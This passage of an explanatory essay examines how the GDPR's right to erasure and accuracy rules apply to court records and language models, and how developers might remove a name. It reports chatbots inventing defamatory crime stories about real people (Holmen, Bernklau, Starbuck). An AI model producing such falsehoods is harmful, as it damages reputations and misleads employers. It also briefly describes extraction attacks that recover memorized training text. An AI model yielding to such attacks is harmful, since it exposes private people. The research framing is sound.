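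In August 2025 Canada's privacy commissioner reached a similar result for search engines. News articles about a criminal charge kept appearing in searches for a person's name after prosecutors dropped the charge. The commissioner found that the harm outweighed the public interest and recommended that Google de-index the articles for that name. Google refused. The commissioner can't issue binding orders under this law, so enforcing the recommendation requires going to Federal Court.

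Indian courts have disagreed about what Indian Kanoon, a free website that makes judgments easy to search, must do for people who were acquitted. In 2021 a man acquitted of drug charges told the Delhi High Court that employers kept finding the judgment. The court issued a temporary order for Google to remove the judgment from its results and for Indian Kanoon to block search engines from it. In 2024 the Madras High Court went further and ordered the site to take down a judgment acquitting another man until his name was removed. The Supreme Court suspended that order in July 2024 so that it could consider the wider question, and the chief justice remarked that judgments are part of the public record. Until the Supreme Court rules, an acquitted person's chances of getting a judgment hidden or removed depend a good deal on which High Court hears the case.

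These remedies leave the official record intact but make it harder to find by a person's name, which restores some of its practical obscurity. They also depend on finding a particular link, article or copy to change. A model's developer can do this for the pages a chatbot retrieves and the files in a training corpus, but no single parameter of the model contains the doctor's name.

### What the GDPR allows people to delete

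Article 17 allows erasure only on certain grounds, and three are likely to matter for court records: the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, it processed the data unlawfully, or the person has objected and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue. Withdrawal of consent is another ground, but it doesn't help a witness who never gave consent.

Even when a ground for erasure applies, an organisation can keep data that it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal duty or public task, or for legal claims. It can also keep data for public archives, research or statistics if erasure would seriously impair that work. A newspaper would rely on the first exception, and an AI developer might too, because its users have a right to receive information. The research exception would fit a university's legal corpus better than a commercial chatbot.

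The GDPR doesn't cover the personal data of dead people, though member states can make their own rules for it. In most of the EU, a murder victim's family therefore can't rely on the victim's right to erasure, even though an AI system is more likely to recall the victim's name than most others. The family can still rely on their own rights if the system's answer is also about them.

Article 10 of the GDPR restricts data about criminal convictions and offences more tightly than most other data. An organisation may process such data only under the control of an official authority, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. In *GC and Others*, the Court of Justice held that such data includes reports of an investigation or trial, whether or not the offence was proved. An AI developer is not an official authority, so on a strict reading it would need a specific legal authorisation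 to train on even one criminal judgment that names the defendant.

Developers would prefer the rule for search engines, which have to act only when someone asks. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted a similar argument in May 2025, when a consumer organisation tried to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The case concerned Article 9, which restricts the use of data about health, religion and similar subjects. Where users had posted such data about other people, the court relied on the principles of *Google Spain* and found no violation (Freshfields, 2025). The ruling came in urgent proceedings, was not a final judgment, and didn't concern court records.

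I doubt the analogy between search engines and model developers fully holds. A search engine can reasonably wait for a request because it can then remove the link within days. A developer that says it can't remove a name from a trained model is asking for the same leniency without being able to offer the prompt removal that justified it. The developer would have a stronger case if it could at least remove the name from its corpus, retrieval system and answers.

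The GDPR applies to courts, but Article 55(3) prevents data protection regulators from supervising them when they act in their judicial capacity. In 2022 the Court of Justice interpreted this broadly enough to cover a Dutch court that had let a journalist see documents from a case. If a European court published the custody judgment, the neighbour would have to ask that court, or another body within the judiciary, to remove her name. A regulator could act against a private legal database or an AI company, so it could order a developer to erase a name that the court was still publishing. The chatbot might then find the name again on the court's website.

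If an organisation has to erase data it made public, Article 17 also requires it to take reasonable steps to tell others who process the data that the person wants links and copies removed. What counts as reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. A small legal publisher could be expected to write to a company that bought its database, but not to the unknown owners of crawlers.

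### Does a model contain personal data?

The right to erasure applies to the model itself only if the model contains personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. In July 2024 the data protection regulator of the German state of Hamburg concluded that no language model does. Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) gives the example of a woman named Mia Müller. A model splits her name into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which contains information about her. The parameters record only a pattern in the German language, that "ller" often follows "Mü" in certain contexts.

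The Hamburg regulator knew that researchers had extracted personal details from models, but didn't think this settled the legal question. It argued that a model can give a correct answer by coincidence, that attacks need expertise, and that checking the results requires training data that companies rarely disclose. Under EU law, means of identification that are illegal or take disproportionate effort don't count, and the regulator thought that such attacks could be both. Denmark's regulator had already taken the view in 2023 that a model doesn't contain personal data.

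On this view, a person can still ask the company that runs a chatbot to correct or erase the chatbot's output. But storing the model isn't data processing, and using it remains lawful even if its developer broke the law during training.

The argument from tokens would also imply that a printed page contains no personal data, since no single letter on it relates to Mia Müller. If a model reliably continues the opening of a judgment with her name and her conviction, its parameters together must contain that information. The argument about effort is stronger, but it fits court records poorly because an anonymized judgment can serve as the prompt. A person checking whether a model has memorized her own conviction also doesn't need the training data to verify the answer.

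The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position five months later. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects a single answer for all models. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in its training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model or that a query would produce it, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. The Board expressly includes probabilistic extraction, so a developer can't pass the test by showing that the model's most likely answer leaves out a person's name.

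The Board doesn't put a number on "insignificant". Suppose that one query in a million about a case produces a protected name. A neighbour's custody dispute that people ask about 50 times a year would then lead to one disclosure every 20,000 years on average, while a notorious murder that people ask about 20 million times a year would lead to 20 disclosures a year. The same probability per query can therefore be harmless or a serious problem, depending on how often people ask about the case.

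Hardly any general-purpose model could pass the Board's test, taken literally, because most can give a head of state's date of birth. But some people in the training corpus may still have nothing to erase. A request under Article 17 concerns one person's data, and a model that contains plenty of information about a president may contain nothing recoverable about the neighbour. Her request may therefore depend on showing that the model can produce her name. The Board suggests that developers let people report such outputs, with instructions for reproducing them.

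If a developer processed the data unlawfully, the Board says regulators can impose fines or temporary restrictions, or order the developer to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. But any order has to be proportionate, and regulators may consider the risk to the person, the volume of data, the cost and whether the developer could retrain the model instead. A regulator seems much more likely to order a company to remove a batch of sealed judgments from the corpus before the next training run than to destroy a leading model because of one witness.

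The choice between the two views matters most for models that people download. Under either view, a company can suppress a name in the output of a chatbot it runs, but not in the output of copies that other people run. A person with such a copy isn't storing personal data on Hamburg's view, but may be on the Board's. The Board also says that a business using somebody else's model should make an appropriate check that the developer trained it lawfully.

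### Rulings and legislation since the Board's opinion

Hamburg's regulator reportedly abandoned its position at the Cologne hearing in May 2025 and expressed serious concerns about Meta's training. In a press release that July announcing a consultation on AI models, Germany's federal regulator stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word (BfDI, 2025).

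Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* describes a copyright case that raised a similar question. In November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics memorized by OpenAI's models were copies, and compared the models' parameters to an MP3 file. OpenAI has appealed. The comparison is a response to one of Hamburg's arguments, that a model differs from an encrypted file because nobody can restore all of the training data from it. Nobody can restore all of a studio recording from an MP3 either, but people can still recognise the song.

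A higher court might not settle the matter soon. The Court of Justice is considering a Hungarian publisher's copyright claim against Google, but *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises that the questions about training are hypothetical and therefore inadmissible. A copyright ruling would in any case be only indirect authority on privacy, because the GDPR protects people's personal data rather than regulating the copying of works.

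Legislation could put some training data outside the right to erasure without settling whether that right reaches a trained model. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that the same data could be personal for one organization and not for another. The Commission based the change partly on a Court of Justice ruling two months earlier in a case about pseudonymized data. Under the narrower definition, a developer that couldn't work out who "R.B." was in an anonymized judgment might not have been handling her personal data. The member states removed the new definition from their draft in February 2026, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026).

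On October 21, 2026, the member states agreed on their negotiating position. It keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymization, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It would also let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so, though people would have a right to object. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the two sides then have to negotiate.

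noyb, an Austrian organisation that brings privacy complaints, opposes the change. In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder Max Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The organisation argues that the text would presume a company's interest to be overriding whenever it uses data in connection with AI, and that the right to object adds nothing because the GDPR already includes it. The second point is correct. The claim that companies could then use the data with virtually no restrictions goes too far for court records, because a legitimate interest doesn't by itself satisfy Article 10.

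If the proposal passes, people would find it harder to get data erased on the ground that the training was unlawful. They would have to object instead, but most witnesses don't know that a developer has their name. The Board's opinion suggests that developers wait a reasonable time between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights first. This would help a witness only if somebody told her about the dataset.

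### The Holmen and Bernklau complaints

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was and got a false story that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder the third and gone to prison for it. The story included his real home town and correct details about his children. With noyb's help, he complained to Norway's data protection regulator on March 20, 2025. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. It isn't an erasure claim about a court record, because there was no court case.

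Holmen wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune (further train) its model so that it stops producing inaccurate results about him. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has since become the lead regulator. noyb still listed the complaint as pending 20 months after filing it.

ChatGPT no longer produces the story. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, noyb attributes this to the chatbot's web search, which now returns news about the complaint. Without search, the underlying model might still produce the story. In a 2024 complaint about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI had said it couldn't correct the data and could only block certain prompts.

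In October 2026, Jansen argued in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether an invented story is data about a person depends on whether it reads as fiction or as fact. By that test, Holmen has a good case against the defence that the story isn't data about anybody, since ChatGPT gave his full name and real details in reply to a factual question. The Board's opinion also treats a model's wrong inferences as personal data. OpenAI's displayed warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't make a statement about a murder accurate.

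Martin Bernklau had reported on trials in and around Tübingen, Germany, for many years when he asked Microsoft's Copilot about himself in August 2024. It described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a fraudster who preyed on widows, and it gave his address and telephone number. Copilot seems to have attributed to him the kinds of crimes he had written about because his byline was on the articles.

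Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but prosecutors declined to pursue it because no human had made the statements. He also complained to the data protection regulator in Bavaria, where Microsoft has its German headquarters. After the regulator contacted Microsoft, the claims disappeared but reportedly came back within days. As far as is publicly known, his complaint never led to a ruling against the company.

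Both men had an advantage over most people in this position because they happened to ask a chatbot about themselves. An employer who gets such an answer may simply reject the applicant.

### Why a false answer needs a different remedy

Erasure removes information that exists somewhere. If a chatbot reveals the neighbour's name from the custody file, a developer can look for the page it retrieved or the documents in its corpus, and removing them reduces the chance that it happens again. The neighbour doesn't need them replaced with anything, since she would be happy for the chatbot to provide no information about her.

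ChatGPT made up the claim that Holmen was a murderer, so there is no source document to delete. The training text about him may have been entirely correct, and deleting it could make matters worse, because a model with less information about a person is left to make up more. He needs the chatbot to give a true answer or respond that it has none. Article 16 of the GDPR, the right to rectification, therefore fits his problem better than Article 17.

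Blocking every answer about a name would stop both kinds of disclosure. That would not hurt a witness who wants to stay obscure, but it would hurt Bernklau, a journalist whose work should be found by people who search for his name. A good remedy for him would correct the connection between his name and the crimes and leave the rest of the answer intact.

When information is true but out of date, either rectification or erasure might be appropriate. If a chatbot's answer mentions that police charged someone with fraud but omits the acquittal, it is accurate but incomplete. Article 16 includes a right to have incomplete data completed, so the developer could add the outcome. The rule in *GC and Others* that a person's current legal position must come first in the search results has a similar effect. The person may still prefer erasure, because a reader who learns about the acquittal also learns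 about the charge. Deleting only the article about the acquittal, for example because the court later sealed the judgment, would be the worst result, since it would leave the model trained only on the charge.

Erasure and accuracy claims also require different evidence. In an erasure case, the parties usually agree on the facts and argue about whether the public still needs them, while an accuracy case requires somebody to establish what is true. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that a person can have a search engine remove a link by giving sufficient evidence that the information is manifestly inaccurate, without first winning a case against the website. Holmen could meet that standard easily, because his children are alive. Someone who disputes a witness's account of an assault could not, and a developer shouldn't decide who was telling the truth.

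Courts can order a company to stop repeating a particular falsehood without deciding what its model contains. Techdirt reported that in 2026 a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI Overviews falsely connected two publishers with scams. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because the claims didn't appear in any of the linked sources. The claimants were companies, which the GDPR doesn't protect, but a person could ask for a similar order. Such an injunction is faster than waiting for regulators to agree on how to treat model parameters. However, it covers only the claims that somebody has noticed, and the chatbot may still make other false claims about the same person.

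## Can a name be taken out of a trained model?

Suppose the violence in the invented Dunmere judgment ended in a murder, and newspapers covered the trial for months. Ruth Baker, the retired midwife next door, gave evidence, so her name is in the trial judgment, two appeals and several hundred articles. A chatbot now names her when anyone asks who heard the shouting. She asks the developer to erase her name, and the developer agrees.

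The developer has five options, which it can combine:

| Remedy | What the developer does | Cost | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the retrieval index | Stops the chatbot from looking up pages that name her | Low | The model's memory, and copies on other pages |
| Output filter | Checks each answer before the user sees it | Low to set up, but it runs on every answer | The model's memory |
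| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline certain questions | Some further training | Most or all of the model's memory |
| Unlearning | Changes the parameters to weaken the memory | Some further training, and damage to other knowledge | Often part of the memory |
| Retraining | Builds a new model without the records | Close to the cost of the original model | Any copies the developer missed |

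The developer should first measure how often the chatbot gives Baker's name. It could ask the question in many wordings, with web search on and off, and calculate the probability that each answer contains her name. Baker can only ask the chatbot repeatedly, which is less conclusive. If 3,000 answers in a row omit her name, the chance of it appearing in any one answer could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence, which is too high if many people ask.

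Removing pages from the retrieval index is the quickest step, but it can fail if the search finds another copy. Search can also mask what the model would answer without it, as it may have done for Holmen, so a test with search switched on can't show whether the name is still in the parameters.

### Filters that look for copied text

In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a strict output filter. If the model's next token would complete a run of tokens from the training data, the filter blocked it and the model had to generate another. To save space, the filter stored only ten-token runs that occurred more than once, which took 1.6 gigabytes for the 800-gigabyte Pile.

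This stopped the models from copying those runs exactly, but they still produced near copies with a misspelled word, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and". The filter in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had a similar weakness. It blocked long matches with public code, but when the researchers gave the variables French names, Copilot produced a well-known piece of code it had otherwise withheld.

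This kind of filter would do little to protect Baker. Her name is much shorter than ten tokens, so a model can put it in a new sentence that matches nothing in the corpus.

### Filters that look for a name

A developer can instead block the name, as OpenAI did in ChatGPT. The first case was probably Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as guilty of bribery. His lawyers told Fortune (2023) that he had reported the bribes and had never been charged. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements.

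By December 2024, users had found six names that made ChatGPT end a conversation with an error message, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). One belonged to Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal, and another to Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection official. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI blocked Scorza's name in response to a GDPR deletion request. The block was crude, but OpenAI had said in a dispute over a wrong date of birth that it couldn't block one detail about a person without blocking everything about them, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*.

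Blocking a name also affects other people who share it. When ChatGPT blocked a sixth name, David Mayer, Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't have used it to sort a class list. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and lifted the block within days. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other names still caused errors. In a report archived by the AI Incident Database, a spokesman said that ChatGPT might withhold information about people "to protect their privacy", but wouldn't discuss individual cases.

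Ruth Baker is a common name too. If 1,000 people share it and users ask about each of them equally often, the filter would block 999 harmless questions for every one it was meant to stop. It would also miss an answer that described her only as the retired midwife who lived next to the flat above Dunmere's only bakery, even though anyone in the town could identify her from that.

A name filter can also reveal whom it protects. ChatGPT users worked out which names were blocked by trying names and comparing results on Reddit. The filter covered only the ChatGPT app, so the same names worked normally in the API, which other companies use to access OpenAI's models.

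Meta had a similar problem in 2025, when Robby Starbuck, the activist who later sued Google, alleged that its chatbot had said he took part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. According to the complaint in *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), Meta eventually removed his name from the chatbot's written answers, but a voice feature then said he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct. *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025) reports that, according to Starbuck, his name still appeared in news stories the chatbot displayed, and users could then ask for more about him. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, apologised and admitted that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem". Starbuck and Meta settled that August, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*, so no court decided whether removing the name was enough.

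A better filter would use a second model to read each answer and block it only if it connected Baker with the murder. People who share her name could then use the chatbot normally, and the filter might also catch answers that describe her without naming her. But the developer would need a list linking every protected person to a case, and courts have good reason not to hand out such a list.

### Training the model to refuse

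In refusal training, the developer writes questions about the case, pairs each with an answer that declines to identify the neighbour, and trains the model further on these pairs. The developer can also teach the model a general rule, such as not naming private witnesses, without needing a list of names.

Text that a model has memorized usually survives later training. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study of coding models that retained most of the text memorized during fine-tuning after later training on human feedback. It also describes an attack that made a chatbot behave as it had before it was trained to follow instructions. The chatbot then produced up to 150 times as much verbatim training text as it did in response to ordinary questions. In other research, further fine-tuning made private details from the original training data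 easier to extract.

A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the name is gone. The developer has to try attacks as well as ordinary questions, and repeat them after every update. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on text in which each email address appeared only once. After further training on other text containing similar names, the researchers could extract 177 addresses that they couldn't extract before. When they removed the overlapping text and repeated that stage of training, they could extract only 10 of the 177. An update containing many other Ruths and Bakers could likewise bring back a name that earlier tests had failed to extract.

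### Unlearning step by step

Unlearning tries to weaken the memory itself. The simplest methods use the loss, the number that training normally reduces. If a model gives Baker's full name a probability *p* at the point where it belongs, the loss on the name is

L = −ln *p*.

At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1. At one in 1,000 it is 6.9, and at one in a million it is 13.8. A basic version of unlearning works like this:

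1. The developer collects a forget set F, the passages that name Baker, and a retain set K, text that the model should still know.
2. It calculates the model's average loss on each set, L_F and L_K.
3. It changes the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces

   J = −L_F + λL_K,

   where λ is a number that sets how much the retain set counts. Because of the minus sign, reducing J raises the loss on the passages about Baker, while the second term keeps the loss on the other text from rising.
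4. It repeats the second and third steps until her name is about as improbable as it would be in a model that had never seen it.

The developer has to choose carefully when to stop, because the loss on the forget set has no upper limit. If this training goes on too long, the model gets worse at everything that resembles those passages. The passages are mostly ordinary English and facts about the trial, so it also helps to raise the loss only on the tokens of her name.

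Even if unlearning removes the name, the model will still complete the phrase "the neighbour who heard the shouting was". It may supply the name of another witness or of someone with no connection to the case. To prevent that, the developer would have to combine unlearning with refusal training, and the test should count wrong names as well as right ones.

### What Hubble's tests found

Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods on the Hubble model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training text. They used invented biographies and passages from little-read books, each of which had appeared 256 times in training. The methods were meant to make the model forget half of these texts and retain the rest. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never been trained on the first half, with no change in how it handled the other.

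One method, SatImp, raises the loss, weighting some tokens more than others. The other two, RMU and RR, disrupt the internal activity that the unwanted text produces in the model. The researchers tried each method with a range of settings. None reached the target, though SatImp came closest. All three weakened the model's memory of the texts to be forgotten, but they also damaged its memory of the half it should have kept and its performance on similar texts it had not been trained on.

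The retain set in these tests was general text from Wikipedia, which might explain why the methods didn't protect similar biographies. Wei and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with a retain set made up of the biographies and passages to be kept. The overall pattern was the same, and RMU and RR did worse than before.

This is a serious problem for court records because judgments resemble each other even more than biographies do. Unlearning Baker's name could make the model less reliable about who committed the murder, or about another case in which a neighbour gave evidence. The test was hard because the model was trained on 256 copies, and a name memorized from fewer copies may be easier to remove. Wei and colleagues didn't try unlearning on their European court cases.

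### Turning down a feature

Another approach changes the model's internal activity as it generates text, without changing its parameters. Researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split this activity into thousands of "features", some of which seem to correspond to recognisable things, such as personal names. If one feature represents a particular name, turning it down should suppress that name and little else.

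Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*. They fine-tuned three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on invented medical notes, each with a name, patient number, phone number and email address. They worked at three depths in each model, which gave 36 combinations of model, depth and type of detail. For each combination, they picked the feature that most reduced the probability of the correct detail.

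Seventeen of the 36 features looked successful by the usual measure, which required the probability of each token to fall by only about a quarter on average. A large enough disturbance of any kind can do that, so Lee and colleagues compared each feature with random changes of the same size. They also checked whether the correct detail had dropped in the model's ranking of possible tokens. Only one of the 36 passed, for names in a Llama model. For some of the others, the random changes suppressed the details more than the feature did.

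The successful intervention changed the model's scores on two medical tests and one general knowledge test by at most one point. Two interventions that failed the stricter checks lowered their models' scores by 12 to 34 points. The models were small and the patients were invented, but comparing an intervention with random changes would be useful in any attempt to remove a name. If random changes hide Baker's name equally well, the developer has probably made the model worse without finding its memory of the name.

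### Retraining, and the people it exposes

If the developer trains a new model from scratch without any text that names Baker, it can't have memorized her name from the old corpus. The main obstacle is cost. Training all the Hubble models took 200,000 hours on A100 chips, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, and even the largest of them was trained on only a thirtieth of the text used for Llama 3. No company will spend many times that sum to retrain a model for one witness, so a developer would collect requests and deal with them in its next model. Baker might wait months and would depend on a filter until then.

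The developer also has to find every copy. Deleting the three judgments does little if several hundred articles remain, and a search for her name will also return other people named Ruth Baker. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, and Xiong and colleagues think memorized details could also pass between models this way, although researchers had not formally studied it. Replacing repeated details before training also helps. Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, cut the extraction of email addresses by about 81% with this method.

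Removing one person's data can expose someone else's. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles with real email addresses inserted, sent it 25,000 prompts and recorded which addresses it produced. They then deleted those addresses from the data and fine-tuned the original GPT-2 again. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but the same prompts produced others that had not appeared before. After four rounds the prompts produced no more addresses, though different prompts might still have produced some.

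Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance, the researchers fine-tuned five more models without deleting anything, and none of these revealed as many new addresses as the models with deletions. They think some addresses were already close to extractable and came out once the more strongly memorized ones were gone. Consistent with this, the newly exposed addresses had been easier for the original model to predict than those that never appeared.

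Removing personal data may still reduce the total number of people exposed. In a separate test, a model trained on all the addresses revealed 283 of them, while one trained on half revealed 57. But the people newly exposed have made no request and won't know anything has changed. Borkar and colleagues tested fine-tuning on email addresses, so the effect may be weaker when a developer removes one name from a whole corpus. The developer can check by testing the model on other witnesses' names before and after removing Baker's.

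### Models that people have downloaded

If the developer has released the model's parameters, nobody can recall them. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old one stays on the computers of everyone who downloaded it, and other people may have shared versions adapted from it. Anyone with a copy can run it without an output filter and can train it further to undo its refusals.

A corrected version could even draw attention to Baker. Someone with both versions could ask each about the murder and look for a name that is much less probable in the corrected one. Borkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which unlearning made it easier to work out whose data a model had been trained on. The developer's last good opportunity to remove her name from an open-weight model is before the release.

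## Which court records should go into a corpus, and in what form?

Removing a name from a trained model is expensive and unreliable, so the best time to protect someone is before training, when a corpus builder decides what to collect. Builders have six main choices: include every court record they find, keep judgments but not filings, leave out the most sensitive kinds of case, replace names, remove duplicates, or leave out court text altogether.

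### One judgment, six choices

Suppose a federal appeals court upholds a man's conviction for breaking his six-year-old stepson's arm on a military base. The judgment in this invented case, *United States v. Corven*, has the stepfather's surname in its title. It calls the boy "T." but names his mother, the teacher who noticed the injury and the doctor who treated it. Later courts will cite the judgment for its ruling that the jury could hear what the boy told the doctor even though the boy never testified. A lawyer filed an appendix with a transcript of a social worker's interview with the boy, and failed to redact his first name on one page. A local newspaper covered the trial.

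| Choice | What it protects | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Include everything | Only what the court and the lawyers removed | Nothing |
| Judgments without filings | The interview, and the first name the lawyer missed | The lawyers' arguments and the evidence |
| No family, youth or sexual offence cases | Everyone in the judgment, if the filter catches it | The ruling on what the jury could hear |
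| Replaced names | The mother, teacher and doctor, and through the mother the boy | The real title of the case, and anything the software replaces by mistake |
| Deduplication | Everyone a little, by reducing repetition | Almost nothing |
| No court text | Everyone, except from the newspaper | American case law |

Sensitive kinds of case are hard to exclude by court and offence alone. *Corven* is an assault prosecution in an ordinary criminal court, so a filter for family courts, youth courts and sexual offences would miss it. A corpus builder would need software that identifies judgments describing harm to a child. If that works, it protects everyone in those cases, but it also removes much of the law on children's evidence. The model would then be weakest on questions that a parent without a lawyer might urgently need to ask.

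Replacing names keeps a judgment's reasoning intact, but the case title is hard to replace. Later judgments refer to the case as *Corven*, so a builder who changes the title in one document leaves the name in all the others. Changing it throughout the corpus would hide the family better, but the model would then cite a case that no lawyer can find. A smaller problem is that old judgments may contain scanning errors, so software that searches for "Corven" won't find "Corvcn". *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* notes such errors in the Caselaw Access Project's text, which was scanned from 40,000 printed volumes.

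Deduplication takes so little effort that every corpus builder should do it, although it leaves the newspaper's account in the corpus. Excluding court text would also leave that account in place, so the model would still learn the family's name from the press, but without the judge's reasoning.

### What the Pile of Law took from courts

Peter Henderson, Mark Krass and colleagues at Stanford kept nearly everything when they built the *Pile of Law* from 35 sources in 2022. Court opinions from CourtListener take up about 79 GB and filings from its RECAP Archive about 70 GB, together more than half of the total. The roughly two million filings go back to 2018 and include briefs and exhibits. The dataset also has some 840,000 decisions on veterans' benefits, rulings on immigration and workers' compensation, judgments from the European Court of Human Rights and two Canadian appeal courts, statutes,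 contracts, and notes for the American bar exam. It leaves out BAILII, a free database of British and Irish judgments, because its terms forbid storing them.

Henderson and colleagues at Stanford found that none of the five earlier projects they reviewed, including GPT-3 and the Pile, had explicitly filtered out sensitive personal information. They proposed that corpus builders borrow rules from courts and government agencies, which have argued for much longer about how to weigh privacy against openness.

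A comparison of legal systems found that nearly all of them protect the identity of minors, and none normally publishes bank account numbers, birth dates or identity numbers. The systems differ on whether to name adults and how long to keep convictions public. Canada seals many criminal records after a period of good behaviour and Germany after a fixed time, but American federal courts almost never remove a criminal case from the public record.

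Even the open systems make exceptions that depend on context. American courts generally let someone who alleges sexual assault use a pseudonym, and veterans' benefits decisions omit the veteran's name. Some protections also apply to information that is already public. For example, a lawyer must leave a full birth date out of a federal filing even if anyone could look it up elsewhere.

Henderson and colleagues advise corpus builders to treat the American rules as a minimum. They think builders should nearly always remove birth dates, account and identity numbers, and the names of children. For other details, builders should consider the context, and could let people ask for removal. A builder who wants stronger protection can follow the German rule and remove all names.

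The dataset's builders did less than this. They checked it for social security numbers and tried to keep search engines from indexing it, but otherwise relied on the courts' own redactions. They said they left names in because some courts ask anyone who reproduces their judgments to do so accurately, and because automatic filters make mistakes. Removing names can also make a judgment unreadable. For example, "In *Brown*, Justice Warren wrote" would no longer identify the case or the judge.

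These are good reasons for keeping the names of judges and precedents. They don't justify leaving in the boy's first name where a lawyer missed it, and a check for social security numbers wouldn't find it. Henderson and colleagues also argue that parties to federal lawsuits have ample notice that their names will become public. Corven had that notice, but the argument doesn't cover the teacher, who was never a party.

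If the mother asked for removal, she would first have to get the source, CourtListener, to change the document, which it does only on a court order. She would then tell the dataset's builders, who would update their copy. The builders say they will consider exceptional cases themselves if the source refuses to remove especially harmful data.

### Teaching a model when a pseudonym is due

Because courts give some people pseudonyms and not others, their decisions contain thousands of examples of when to withhold a name. Henderson and colleagues tested whether a model could learn this pattern from published decisions of the Board of Immigration Appeals, which gives full names for some applicants and only initials for others. They split the decisions into paragraphs, hid every term that referred to the applicant, and trained a small language model to predict whether the original text had used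 a full name or initials.

The model reached an F1 score of about 80% on paragraphs outside its training data. This score combines the share of its pseudonym predictions that were right with the share of pseudonym paragraphs it found. If both shares were 80%, the model would miss one in five pseudonym paragraphs.

To find out what the model had learned, the researchers added one sentence to each of a set of short biographies from another dataset. The model was more likely to recommend a pseudonym when the sentence described the person as a refugee or a victim of torture, and less likely when it mentioned a criminal offence. This matches federal regulations, which restrict disclosure about asylum and torture claims but allow it in connection with criminal proceedings. However, many of the words most associated with pseudonyms were general legal terms, so the model had probably also learned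 patterns unrelated to privacy.

Another test used about 500 paragraphs from American judgments in which someone appears as "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe". For each sentence, the researchers made 100 versions with ordinary names and measured how strongly a model preferred the pseudonym. A model trained on the Pile of Law preferred it by about three points more than a standard model did. The Pile of Law model slightly preferred "Jane Doe" in general, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

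A third comparison suggests why one rule won't suit every name. A tool for cleaning medical records found doctors' names in about 26% of workers' compensation decisions but only 0.36% of veterans' decisions. Henderson and colleagues think the compensation board names doctors because fraud by doctors is more common there, so readers have a reason to know who the doctors are.

An error rate of this size is too high for automatic use, though current models could surely do better than a small one from 2022. A harder problem is that the examples record what courts did, and American courts usually use a pseudonym only if someone asks. A witness may therefore be fully named only because they had no lawyer. A model trained on these decisions would learn to leave the same kinds of people unprotected, so it would be more useful for flagging doubtful cases for a person to review than for deciding them.

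### What newer corpora do

Builders have since automated the easy redactions, such as masking contact details in the Common Pile, but the names remain. Kandpal and colleagues deduplicated the collection, then reintroduced some repetition during training. Their longer run went through some sources up to 16 times, and both of their models finished on a selection of high-quality text, at the stage when models memorize most. *Common Corpus* (2025), a multilingual collection of about the same size, cites Microsoft's Presidio, a tool for masking personal data that can look for names as well as numbers.

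Apertus, a family of open models that Swiss universities released in September 2025, goes further on opt-outs and memorization. Its developers applied websites' newer robots.txt files to old crawls, so if a court's website had since blocked AI crawlers, they removed its pages even from crawls made years earlier. Copies of the court's judgments on other sites would remain.

Apertus also uses a training method called Goldfish loss, which skips a small selection of tokens when it adjusts the model. It skips the same tokens whenever the same passage comes up again, so the model never learns to predict them from that passage and has trouble reciting it at length. This should protect long passages much better than names. If the method skips one token in 50, a name of three tokens loses at least one of them only

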